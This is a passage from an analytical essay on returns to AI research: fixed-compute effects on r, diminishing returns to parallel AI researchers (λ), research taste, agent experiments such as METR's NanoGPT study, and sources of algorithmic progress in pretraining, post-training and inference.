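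The time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which lends this some support because the Transformer already existed in 2019 and the gain came without a larger training run. But part of the gain came from better data and changes in model size. With both held fixed, Gundlach measured an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer working under American restrictions on chip exports, is a more ambiguous case. Sanderson and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better, though they acknowledge that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. The model also used a mixture-of-experts design, which helps most at large scale, and it came after other developers had shown what was possible. DeepSeek therefore shows that a shortage of chips can lead a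 developer to use compute more efficiently, but it provides little evidence of how fast the frontier would advance if every developer's compute were fixed.

### What fixed hardware does to r

If the effects of algorithms and compute multiply, r does not change when training runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 would then need correcting only for the lack of growth in compute for experiments.

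If part of the past gains appeared only because training runs grew, the usual calculation overstates r. The table compares r at the frontier with r at a fixed small scale, assuming that research effort triples every year. The last row uses figures from an earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Forethought discusses. In that version, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 when compute grew and 155-fold when compute was fixed at 10^18 calculations.

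| Figures | Yearly gain at the frontier | r | Yearly gain at a fixed small scale | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Current version, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Earlier version, 2017 to 2025 | 3.5 | 1.13 | 1.9 | 0.57 |

Holding scale fixed cuts r by between a half and two thirds. Another calculation gives a similar result. If efficiency triples every year and larger training runs alone would raise it by 63 per cent a year, research accounts for the remaining factor of 3 / 1.63, or 1.84. If research effort also triples every year, r falls from 1 to 0.56. Forethought's August 2025 paper multiplied its estimate by 9/16, which is also about 0.56, to remove gains from new hardware scales. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the 9/16 came from image recognition.

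Even the lower figures may be too high, because they include the Transformer. Forethought points out that at 10^18 calculations, the switch from LSTMs accounts for almost all of the 155-fold gain. The changes that work at any scale gave a factor of 2.6 between 2017 and 2023, or about 17 per cent a year, which would put r at about 0.15. That leaves out better data and everything that happens after pretraining, so it is closer to a lower bound than a central estimate. Estimates of r will be higher for periods that include a new architecture, and one discovery of this size is not enough to estimate how often they occur.

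In the extreme equation, once algorithms are ahead of compute, further gains in A leave capability unchanged, so the loop strength is zero whatever the value of r. In milder cases, capability still responds to algorithms, but less than it responds to compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that ordinary scaling laws measure only the response to compute, and that separating the two responses would require estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales.

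A developer with fixed hardware could still enlarge its biggest training runs by moving compute away from experiments. If final runs take about a tenth of its research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, it could make them several times larger. That would produce some of the gains that appear only at larger scale, but the developer couldn't repeat it once the compute had been moved.

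When compute stopped growing, r would fall, but it would recover if researchers could redirect their search and find methods that need less compute. Recovering half of the lost growth would bring r from 0.56 back to about 0.78. r could rise further, because nobody has searched for compute-saving methods as hard as laboratories have searched for methods that scale. But such methods may be scarce, and past data cannot show whether they are, because compute has grown throughout the period the data cover.

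Forethought gives a reason why dependence on scale could raise r instead. Even if the stock of chips stopped growing in, say, 2030, it would support far larger training runs than today's. At that scale, many new methods might become worthwhile, and their advantages would be easier to notice. At today's scale, a flawed early version of the Transformer would beat a well-tuned LSTM by a huge margin, so finding it would take less skill than it did in 2017. An acceleration that began after many more years of compute growth would then start with a backlog of unexplored ideas, and an r measured on smaller training runs could be too low.

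## Diminishing returns to parallel researchers

A developer that hands its research to AI systems could go from a thousand researchers to the equivalent of a million almost at once. The resulting speed-up in discoveries depends on the duplication exponent λ, which describes how the rate of discovery responds to research effort at a given moment. The table gives the speed-up at four values of λ, assuming that computing power does not limit experiments.

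| Researchers multiplied by | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 8 | 63 | 178 |

Doubling a laboratory's staff would speed up discovery by a similar amount in every column. With a thousand times the staff, discovery would be 4 times as fast in the first column and 178 times as fast in the last.

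### Why extra researchers add less

Economists call the loss from duplicated research "stepping on toes". *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) describes two ways it happens. Two researchers unaware of each other's work may find the same improvement in inkjet printing. Or firms may knowingly race to patent the same invention, such as a more powerful computer chip, and only the winner's work adds anything new.

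Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, compare these diminishing returns to congestion. A firm expects a new researcher to discover as much as the average researcher, but other firms would have made some of those discoveries anyway. In Jones's equation, an extra researcher adds λ times as much as the average one, so if λ is 0.5, half of the newcomer's apparent output is duplication.

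Some research steps also have to happen in sequence. Forethought illustrates this with the saying that nine women can't make a baby in a month. If a ten-week project includes four weeks of training runs that each depend on the previous result, enough researchers could shrink the other six weeks to almost nothing, but the project would still take four weeks, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5. A constant λ implies no such limit, so a value fitted to modest changes in staff may overstate the effect of a thousandfold increase.

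Members of larger groups also spend more time keeping one another informed. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of a hundred has 4,950.

Finally, a laboratory that expands quickly may have to hire less suitable people. If the analyst measures effort by headcount, these recruits' weaker results show up as a lower λ. Bloom and colleagues use a wage-based measure, which already counts them as less effort because they should earn less. This is their main reason for using a λ of 1 as the benchmark. They add that research productivity would still fall with a lower λ, but at a different rate. A λ of 0.75, for example, would lower their β for the US economy from 3.1 to about 2.3 and leave r at 0.32.

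### Two fields with the same r

If r is fixed, a lower λ also means a lower β, because r is λ/β. In a field with lower values of both, extra researchers speed up progress less, and progress slows less as ideas get harder to find. The field has the same threshold for acceleration as one with a high λ, but it responds more slowly to any change.

Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year, and then AI systems take over all the research and raise the number of researchers a hundredfold. From then on, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency.

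| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First jump in the pace of progress | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Time for efficiency to double just after the jump | 1.9 months | 2 weeks |
| If r = 1.2, time until the pace doubles again | 2.3 years | 3.4 months |
| If r = 0.8, time until the pace halves | 3.0 years | 4.6 months |

With an r of 1.2, both fields accelerate, but the low-λ field takes years to make the progress that the high-λ field makes in a few months. This is partly because the high-λ field gets a larger first jump, and partly because it needs only a thousandfold gain in efficiency to double its pace, while the low-λ field needs a millionfold gain.

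With an r of 0.8, the high-λ field slows down much sooner but remains the faster of the two for more than two years. λ may therefore be more useful than r for predicting how disruptive the first year of automated research would be.

### Estimates from the economics of growth

λ is harder to measure than r, since smooth growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. Jones and Williams found a way round this by using studies of how much research pays. These studies compare industries and estimate how much faster productivity grows when an industry spends more of its output on research. If Jones's equation holds, the estimated return equals λ × g / s, where g is productivity growth and s is research spending as a share of output. Turning this round gives

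λ = return × s / g

In their 1999 paper, Jones and Williams use deliberately low figures for the return (30 per cent) and for s (2.2 per cent). With productivity growth of 1.25 per cent a year, λ is about 0.5, which they regard as a plausible lower bound. Counting government research raises s to 3.1 per cent and λ to 0.74.

The bound depends on the accuracy of the studies behind it. Industries may spend more on research because they are growing, which would lead the studies to overestimate the return and therefore λ. The method also gives little information about how high λ could be. A 1997 paper by Jones and Williams reviews estimates of the return, which average about 28 per cent for an industry's own research and nearly 100 per cent once they include benefits to other industries. A return of 100 per cent would put λ at about 1.8.

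Direct estimates tend to be lower. Samuel Kortum obtained about 0.2 in 1992, but Jones and Williams doubt the figure, partly because it relies on patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a meta-analysis of published estimates, also found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research by labour or used instrumental variables. Random errors in the effort data bias estimates of λ downward, and a good instrument removes this bias, so the average of 0.2 may well be too low.

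For software, the fit to the chess program Stockfish gave a λ of 0.39, and the estimate for image recognition was too imprecise to be useful. Most of this evidence is compatible with a λ between 0.2 and 0.75. In that range, a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up research by a factor of 4 to 178.

### The value used for AI research

Forethought uses a λ of 0.6 in its simulation of automated AI research, but says it knows of no good evidence for the number. It multiplies this by 0.5, the weight it gives to labour as opposed to experimental compute. With the resulting exponent of 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware raises the pace of progress by about 23 per cent.

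The simulation lets this product vary from 0.15 to 0.6. If labour's weight stays at 0.5, λ ranges from 0.3 to 1.2. At the top of that range, AI researchers would have to help one another more than they hinder one another.

Forethought considers λ less important than r. Its simulation draws the first jump in pace from a separate range, 2-fold to 32-fold. In the simulation, a low λ therefore slows the later acceleration but doesn't shrink the jump, although in the underlying equation it would do both.

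A survey that Forethought cites gives another, rougher way to estimate λ. Five AI researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be if 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each human researcher. Their direct answers imply that software would progress about 10 times as fast. When they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total came to about 28.

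If labour has a weight of 0.5 and speed has no duplication loss, the first answer implies a λ of about 0.35 and the second about 0.96. The same five people's answers span nearly the whole plausible range of λ.

### Copies of one model

Some of the causes of the stepping-on-toes effect don't apply to copies of an AI system. The millionth copy is as capable as the first, so adding copies doesn't lower the average ability of the workforce. Copies that work for one developer have no reason to race one another for a patent, though rival developers would still race. Both points suggest a higher λ than growth economists have found for whole economies. But training runs still have to follow one another, and identical copies may duplicate more work than people do.

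Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and tend to favor the same next step, whereas people working on the same problem bring different training and hunches. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026) makes the general point that a group with the same goal, evidence and starting point can follow many lines of inquiry and end up with effectively the same knowledge.

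Copies of an AI researcher can share findings immediately, which should reduce repeated work, but sharing what has worked also draws them towards the same idea. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) models this trade-off mathematically. In its main example, raising the rate at which agents copy one another from 0 to 0.95 cuts the expected number of distinct proposals from 6.2 to 1.4.

Sharing results also doesn't reveal what another agent is about to try. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four coding agents rewrote a software library in assembly language and could read one another's attempts and notes. Two of them independently chose the same next feature. They noticed, and one recorded the overlap in the shared notes, but the two then duplicated a second feature. One agent had announced that it was working on that feature, but the other would have known only by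 rereading the right note. Both overlaps happened within 13 minutes, and the second version of each feature did not improve the best score.

Human teams also duplicate work through poor coordination, and a better system for claiming tasks might prevent most of that. Duplication among agents that think alike would be harder to prevent, because an agent whose first idea is taken may not have a second one that is as good.

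### Many agents on one problem

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned up to 100 agents to each of 12 tasks, from writing fast programs for graphics chips to constructing formal proofs. An automatic checker scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. Most agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and ran for 12 hours each.

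Adding more agents that worked separately soon brought little further improvement. Fifty agents achieved between 81 and 100 per cent of the improvement that a hundred did. Chance would produce this pattern. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2. Each tenfold increase in agents adds less than the last, and the curve of improvement against number of agents eventually flattens more than it would under any constant positive λ.

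Agents did better when they shared a forum, but adding more agents to a team eventually lowered its score. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, a team of ten averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. But when Wang and colleagues enlarged a single team from 64 to 100 agents, its score fell on all four tasks where they tested this. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four, by between 8 and 30 per cent.

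The benefit of extra agents therefore depends a good deal on how the developer organises them, and the best arrangement is not obvious. Wang and colleagues found that teams did worse when one agent acted as manager and assigned the work. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) got its best results by giving each of four agents a specialised role. Sharing experience without specialised roles helped in five of seven comparisons, and combining the two produced the fastest programs in all seven. The two experiments used different models and team sizes, so both findings may be correct.

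The tasks closest to AI research also give mixed results. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks, by 21 per cent on one of them, but not on nanochat, which involves improving the training of a small language model.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) had more success on nanochat with a team of agents that debated proposals before running them. The team reached a target in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. When both continued from the team's best model, the team found seven more improvements and the single agent found none in 100 experiments. The team also put more thought into each experiment, so its advantage may come more from choosing better experiments than from working in parallel.

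None of these results estimates λ, which describes a whole research programme. A developer with a thousand copies could spread them over a hundred separate problems, and duplication would stay low until worthwhile problems ran short.

### Speed instead of numbers

A developer can also use software gains to make each AI researcher think faster. A researcher that works twice as fast does not duplicate its own work, and it can move faster through steps that must be done in order, which a larger group could not do at the same time.

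Forethought therefore applies λ to the number of copies but not to their speed when it estimates the first jump. With labour's weight at 0.5, having 30 times as many copies speeds up progress 2.8-fold (30^0.3), and running them 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold (30^0.5). Multiplied together, these give the 15-fold speed-up predicted by Forethought's simple model.

The distinction between more researchers and faster ones could also affect whether progress accelerates. Forethought's later calculation applies λ to all growth in AI labour, including growth from faster thinking. With its median values (λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and a weight of 0.5), r is 1.2. If all later software gains went into speed instead, λ would no longer apply, and r would be 0.5 / 0.25, or 2. Actual gains would probably be a mixture of speed and numbers, and faster thinking does not shorten a training run.

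Wang and colleagues found one case in which adding a second agent helped more than speeding up the first. On the network task, a single agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for 6 hours, the same total time as one agent working for 12, averaged 5.4 points more than one agent working for 6. Doubling an agent's working time should, if anything, help more than doubling its thinking speed, because it also doubles the time available for experiments.

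The cause may be that current agents tend to stall in long sessions. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, a team of agents that periodically discarded its session history finished 15 per cent ahead of ordinary parallel agents on one task, even though the ordinary agents were still improving. If developers fix the stalling, extra speed could regain the advantage that Forethought attributes to it.

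## Better researchers versus more researchers

A developer can use a gain in software efficiency to run more copies of the AI researcher it already has, or to train a better one. Extra copies duplicate work and share the same chips, so one better researcher may be worth many ordinary ones.

### Counting effective researchers

Cunningham and colleagues combine the number of AI researchers and their ability in one formula:

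N = K × C^γ

Here N is the number of effective researchers, K is the inference compute they run on, and C is capability. A 1 per cent gain in capability has the same effect on N as γ per cent more inference compute. This exponent γ is unrelated to the γ in the time-horizon calculation.

Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3 if C is e raised to the power of the Epoch Capabilities Index. One more point on the index then makes the same inference compute worth 16 to 35 per cent more, and ten more points make it worth 4.5 to 20 times as much.

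These values of γ come from the trade-off between training and inference compute. A developer can reach a given result by training a stronger model or by using more compute to run a weaker one, for example by generating many answers and keeping the best. Cunningham and colleagues take the exchange rate between the two from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson. They divide it by a second estimate, that 1 per cent more training compute raises C by about 6.5 per cent. Multiplying γ by 6.5 recovers the exchange rate, at which 1 per cent more training compute is worth about 1 to 2 per cent more inference compute. γ looks small only because C rises steeply with compute on this scale.

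If gains in algorithmic efficiency work like extra training compute, the same exchange rate gives the value of a better researcher. The table shows two ways to use a doubling of training efficiency. The first row uses Forethought's estimate of how much gains in training efficiency also improve the efficiency of running a model. The other rows assume that the better model takes no more compute to run than the old one.

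| Use of a doubling in training efficiency | Effective researchers multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Same ability, more copies | 1.4 to 2 |
| Same number of copies, better model, γ = 0.15 | 2.0 |
| Same number of copies, better model, γ = 0.3 | 3.9 |

On these figures, training a better model is at least as good a use of the gain as running more copies. In practice a developer would probably do both. Forethought quotes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold rise in effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A million-fold rise is about 20 doublings. The extra copies and speed account for 12 of them, which leaves about eight for greater ability.

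A gain in capability raises total research effort by γ times the share of research spending that goes to inference. If inference took half the budget, using a doubling of training efficiency to train a better model would multiply research effort by about 1.4 to 2.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that their γ is out of date and that the two estimates behind it cover different tasks and different generations of models. A more serious problem is that a constant γ implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. At a γ of 0.3, twenty times the compute makes up for a ten-point deficit on every task, including tasks that the weaker model cannot do at all. This trade is most plausible where picking out the best of many attempts takes little time or compute, but in research, checking an attempt often requires another experiment.

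### Research taste as its own feedback path

Researchers use "taste" for the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning the right lesson from them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats taste as a separate quantity in its model of AI progress, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, automating coding lets a developer run experiments faster, while automating taste makes each experiment more valuable. The model has AI systems first replace all of a developer's coders, then match the taste of its best researcher, and finally improve themselves without human researchers.

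In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments the developer can run. That number depends on both coding labour and experimental compute, so extra AI coders run into the compute ceiling described earlier. The ceiling does not apply to taste, because taste multiplies the number of experiments.

Suppose that a developer's computing power is fixed and the number of experiments has stopped rising. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency A brings m doublings of taste, then

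(1/A) × dA/dt = constant × A^(m − β)

Improvements in taste alone accelerate progress if m is greater than β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. The ratio m/β corresponds to r in the case where the developer adds copies.

In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. If β were 0.25, the median value in Forethought's simulation, a tenfold rise in effective compute would have to improve the AI systems' taste by more than 1.4 standard deviations to meet this condition. If β were 0.5, the required improvement would be 2.7 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the median researcher to the best in 300.

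A survey of 12 people gave some support to the idea that, within the human range, equal steps in ability multiply research taste by the same factor. Nobody knows whether this holds beyond that range. If it did, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median taste.

Accordingly, in some of the model's simulations AI goes from the level of the best humans to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration fades until more compute arrives. With the values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gives a 38 per cent chance of a taste-only singularity. The step from automated coding to superintelligence takes less than a year in 26 per cent of his simulations. His overall estimate is higher, at 30 per cent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research.

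*AI 2027*, an earlier forecast from the same group, shows how much taste can matter. According to Forethought, it estimated that AI systems matching the best human coders would speed up progress 5-fold, and that superhuman researchers would speed it up 417-fold. Almost all of the difference comes from better judgement rather than more code.

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* contains a more extreme version of the argument, in which a researcher with enough taste could infer the next design from experiments others had already run. But people acquire taste largely by seeing how experiments turn out, and their taste goes out of date as research moves into unfamiliar areas. If AI systems learn taste the same way, m would depend on the supply of experiments, and the compute ceiling would apply again.

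The project's later updates mostly concern the first stage, and automating coding earlier would not show that m exceeds β. In the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

### Improvements out of reach

What if some discoveries are simply beyond a given AI system, however many copies work on them? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick fruit faster than people but can reach only the lower branches. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with λ and r, their equation is

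share of apples left = h × e^(−s_H × x_H − s_A × x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−s_H × x_H)

Agents can reach a share h of the apples. x_H and x_A are spending on people and on agents, and s_H and s_A are how quickly each finds unpicked apples per unit of spending. Both people and agents reduce the first term, but only people reduce the second.

Suppose that agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The table shows the share of all apples picked when a developer spends its whole budget on either agents or people. A budget of 1 lets people alone pick 63 per cent.

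| Budget | All on people | All on agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 70% | 40% |

The agents do better than people at small budgets but worse at large ones. Doubling the agents' budget from 0.3 to 0.6 adds only two points, so two agents are not worth two people even if one agent is worth one person. The best plan is to spend about 0.18 on agents first and the rest on people. Each dollar spent on people then removes the same proportion of the remaining apples as it would have without agents, so the agents move progress forward once without changing its later pace.

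This differs from the models built on r, in which more AI labour keeps adding to the pace of discovery. Those models record the state of a technology as a single number, A. Cunningham and Shetty track easy and hard discoveries separately, so progress depends on who has already searched where. Each new generation of AI models would bring a jump and then a stall. Total progress could still look smooth, because developers release models often and people also use AI to speed up their own work.

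Agents can still improve themselves in this model. The improvements they find make the next generation more capable, and progress sustains itself if enough undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' current ability and each one adds enough capability. This requires each doubling of the agents' time horizon to let them find improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon.

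Cunningham and Shetty's evidence is mostly about small, checkable gains. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model over two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they improved training time by 11 per cent. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, two AI-assisted entries each gained about 1 per cent. Muon, a method that people devised for updating a model's parameters, cut training time in the contest by 21 per cent.

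It is uncertain how far agents can reach up the tree. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that agents' improvements as of March 2026 were worth about a week of professional work, and in another that they were worth about a month. The model also leaves out shortages of experimental compute and the possibility that a human discovery opens up new work for agents.

### Spending more on the same agent

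In July 2026, METR (2026) tested this pattern on the NanoGPT contest. It measured an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is a better use of money than the person only below that budget.

METR first estimated how much human labour progress had required. It combined two leading contributors' accounts of the time they had spent with a language model's estimates for the other entries. Each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This figure hardly changed while training time halved from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β near zero over the period. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

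It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for model use and computing, over as long as five days. The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR ran the results again. The two best models made real gains:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement after checking | about 1.5% | about 1% |
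| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Share of the improvement worth keeping | about 60% | about 50% |

At METR's price, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4 per cent. The contest's maintainer, who judged which changes were worth keeping, liked a few of the agents' changes but described their work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One of the human contributors told METR that they had been short of ideas, not compute.

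The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1 per cent gain costs people. If it cost $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful, since experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. A cheaper set-up would let agents reach their plateau sooner, but METR doubts that it would raise the plateau. The starting record already included some improvements by AI systems, which leaves fewer for the next agent to find. The study also doesn't cover people working with agents, who might do better than either alone.

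### Research without a score

Agents working on NanoGPT have a number to improve, but much AI research has no such measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and those papers' authors graded the results.

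Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The authors nevertheless scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

More copies or a larger budget would probably have helped little, because the agents didn't recognise when their work was unfinished. Both finished with over half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, after testing ideas on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

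Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own coding tool and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team acknowledge that they are known for their views on self-improvement. Their co-authors, they report, disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had locked onto an early idea. The team members also leave open how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. They say developers might get a long way by improving things they can score, such as efficiency, but doubt that this would lead to explosive progress.

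### Good choices and good projects

AI systems look better in tests of individual research decisions. Anthropic has compared its models' decisions with those of people. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, reports a result of 60 per cent for Claude Mythos, where 50 per cent would mean that the model's judgement was as good as a human researcher's. This evidence is second-hand, and it concerns a company's claim about its own model. If the quality of decisions follows a bell curve with the same spread for the model and for people, 60 per cent means that the model's average decision is about a third of a standard deviation better, and 64 per cent would mean half a standard deviation.

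Other tests are harder to interpret. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) uses 92 comparisons to check whether models can identify which research proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer. Models are scored on agreement with those researchers, so the test cannot show whether a model's judgement is better than theirs. *TastyBench* avoids this problem by asking models to predict which papers will gain citations fastest. Models close to the frontier did badly, but its developers suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research.

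AI agents can score well on single decisions and still fail at whole projects, as they did with the two rejected papers. The graders in that study found the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the projects failed later, when the agents had to judge weak evidence and abandon a bad plan. AI systems may therefore get better at choosing individual experiments well before they can run a project, and the AI Futures model would not capture the difference because it uses a single number for taste. To estimate m, a laboratory would have to measure both skills in a series of models whose training compute it knows, then check how much further each model's choices advance the research with the same number of experiments.

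## Returns in pretraining, post-training and inference

Estimates of r usually treat AI software as one technology, but developers improve it in at least three areas, pretraining, post-training and inference (running the finished model), and the returns to research probably differ between them. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is unclear what laboratories' experimental compute is made up of, so outsiders cannot link progress in each area to the research that produced it.

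### Pretraining: better methods or better data

A pretraining run can get more from the same compute through a better network design, a better rule for updating the parameters, or better training text. The usual estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year covers all of these.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of the gain. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model family that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, although he considers their designs and training methods practically identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tasks used to evaluate models. Millidge admits he offers no detailed evidence. Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so the comparison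 does not isolate the effect of data quality.

Ho and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They divided the gains in language models into those from better use of parameters and those from better use of text. In each of 12 comparisons between an older and a newer model, better use of text explained roughly seven times as much of the improvement as better use of parameters. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that data will not become a bottleneck, since better methods let models learn more from the same text.

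But the two findings may be compatible. Ho and colleagues' equation shows only that newer models needed less text to reach a given score. They acknowledge that it does not show whether the text was better or the models learned more from it. Ho later called the split between data and parameters weak evidence in Epoch AI's 2026 review, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attribute most of the gains to parameters instead. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* found that innovations mostly saved compute rather than data.

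Millidge proposed a direct test: training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small version of this test. Its researchers trained models with different combinations of open training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 calculations per run. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model. The oldest collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the newest came from far larger web crawls with much more sophisticated filtering. They scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

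| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain in efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Better text | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

The separate gains would multiply to 44, so they overlap a good deal. If pretraining research had tripled every year, the joint rate would give an r of only about 0.4.

The result supports Millidge, but perhaps only for small models. A large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text, so careful selection may help it less. Much research on model design also served to keep very large training runs stable, which saves nothing in a small run. The choice of tests matters too. A collection that included scientific papers, legal opinions and code did worse than the Reddit-linked pages, but a coding test might have reversed that order.

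If data is the main source of progress, automation could help a lot at first. The researchers cite Ryan Greenblatt's point that AI systems could test many data improvements by training on different selections and comparing the results. But most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same web crawl, and nobody can keep refining a fixed stock forever. Chan and colleagues warn that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Synthetic text might fill the gap, but the experiment did not test it.

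### Post-training

Developers improve post-training with better training procedures and better practice tasks for models. Millidge describes reinforcement learning environments that copy websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, often down to the pixel.

Researchers usually express a post-training gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Epoch AI's review collects estimates of 5-fold to 30-fold for individual techniques, and of about 10-fold for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. These are one-time gains, so the annual rate depends on how often they occur. One tenfold technique every two years would amount to 3.2-fold a year, and one every four years to 1.8-fold. The main annual figure is Anthropic's threefold, which the company calls informal and does not explain. Ho thinks there is too little public data on post-training compute to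 estimate a reliable trend.

The research input is also poorly documented. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that produce training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI laboratories. He guesses that laboratories' spending on such data grows three- to fourfold a year. If both his guess and Anthropic's threefold figure were right, r for post-training would be between 0.8 and 1, but neither growth figure is very reliable.

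Some of these gains also depend on earlier pretraining. According to Millidge, reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks by themselves. A model as weak as GPT-2 would have given it little to reinforce. Crediting the whole gain to post-training research therefore overstates the returns to that research.

Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, but that developers might be able to keep expanding the supply of post-training data. AI systems could help design practice environments for post-training. That would favour automation in post-training if skills learned in those environments carry over to other work.

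### What falling prices measure

Inference software improves when a model can produce the same answer with fewer calculations or less memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example from attention, the step in which a model refers back to earlier words. A variant from 2019 greatly reduced the memory needed for long texts but performed worse. Later variants recovered most of the lost performance while keeping memory use low.

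Outsiders cannot observe these savings directly, so they follow the price of a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* tracked this price on six benchmarks over three years and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance, with a median of about 50-fold. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data and may not continue. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar rate. In June 2023 GPT-4 cost about 60 cents on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and a later open model got the same score for about 0.14 cents.

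In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token, and found a slower decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new reasoning model writes five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves. Their data also start later than Epoch AI's and cover many more models.

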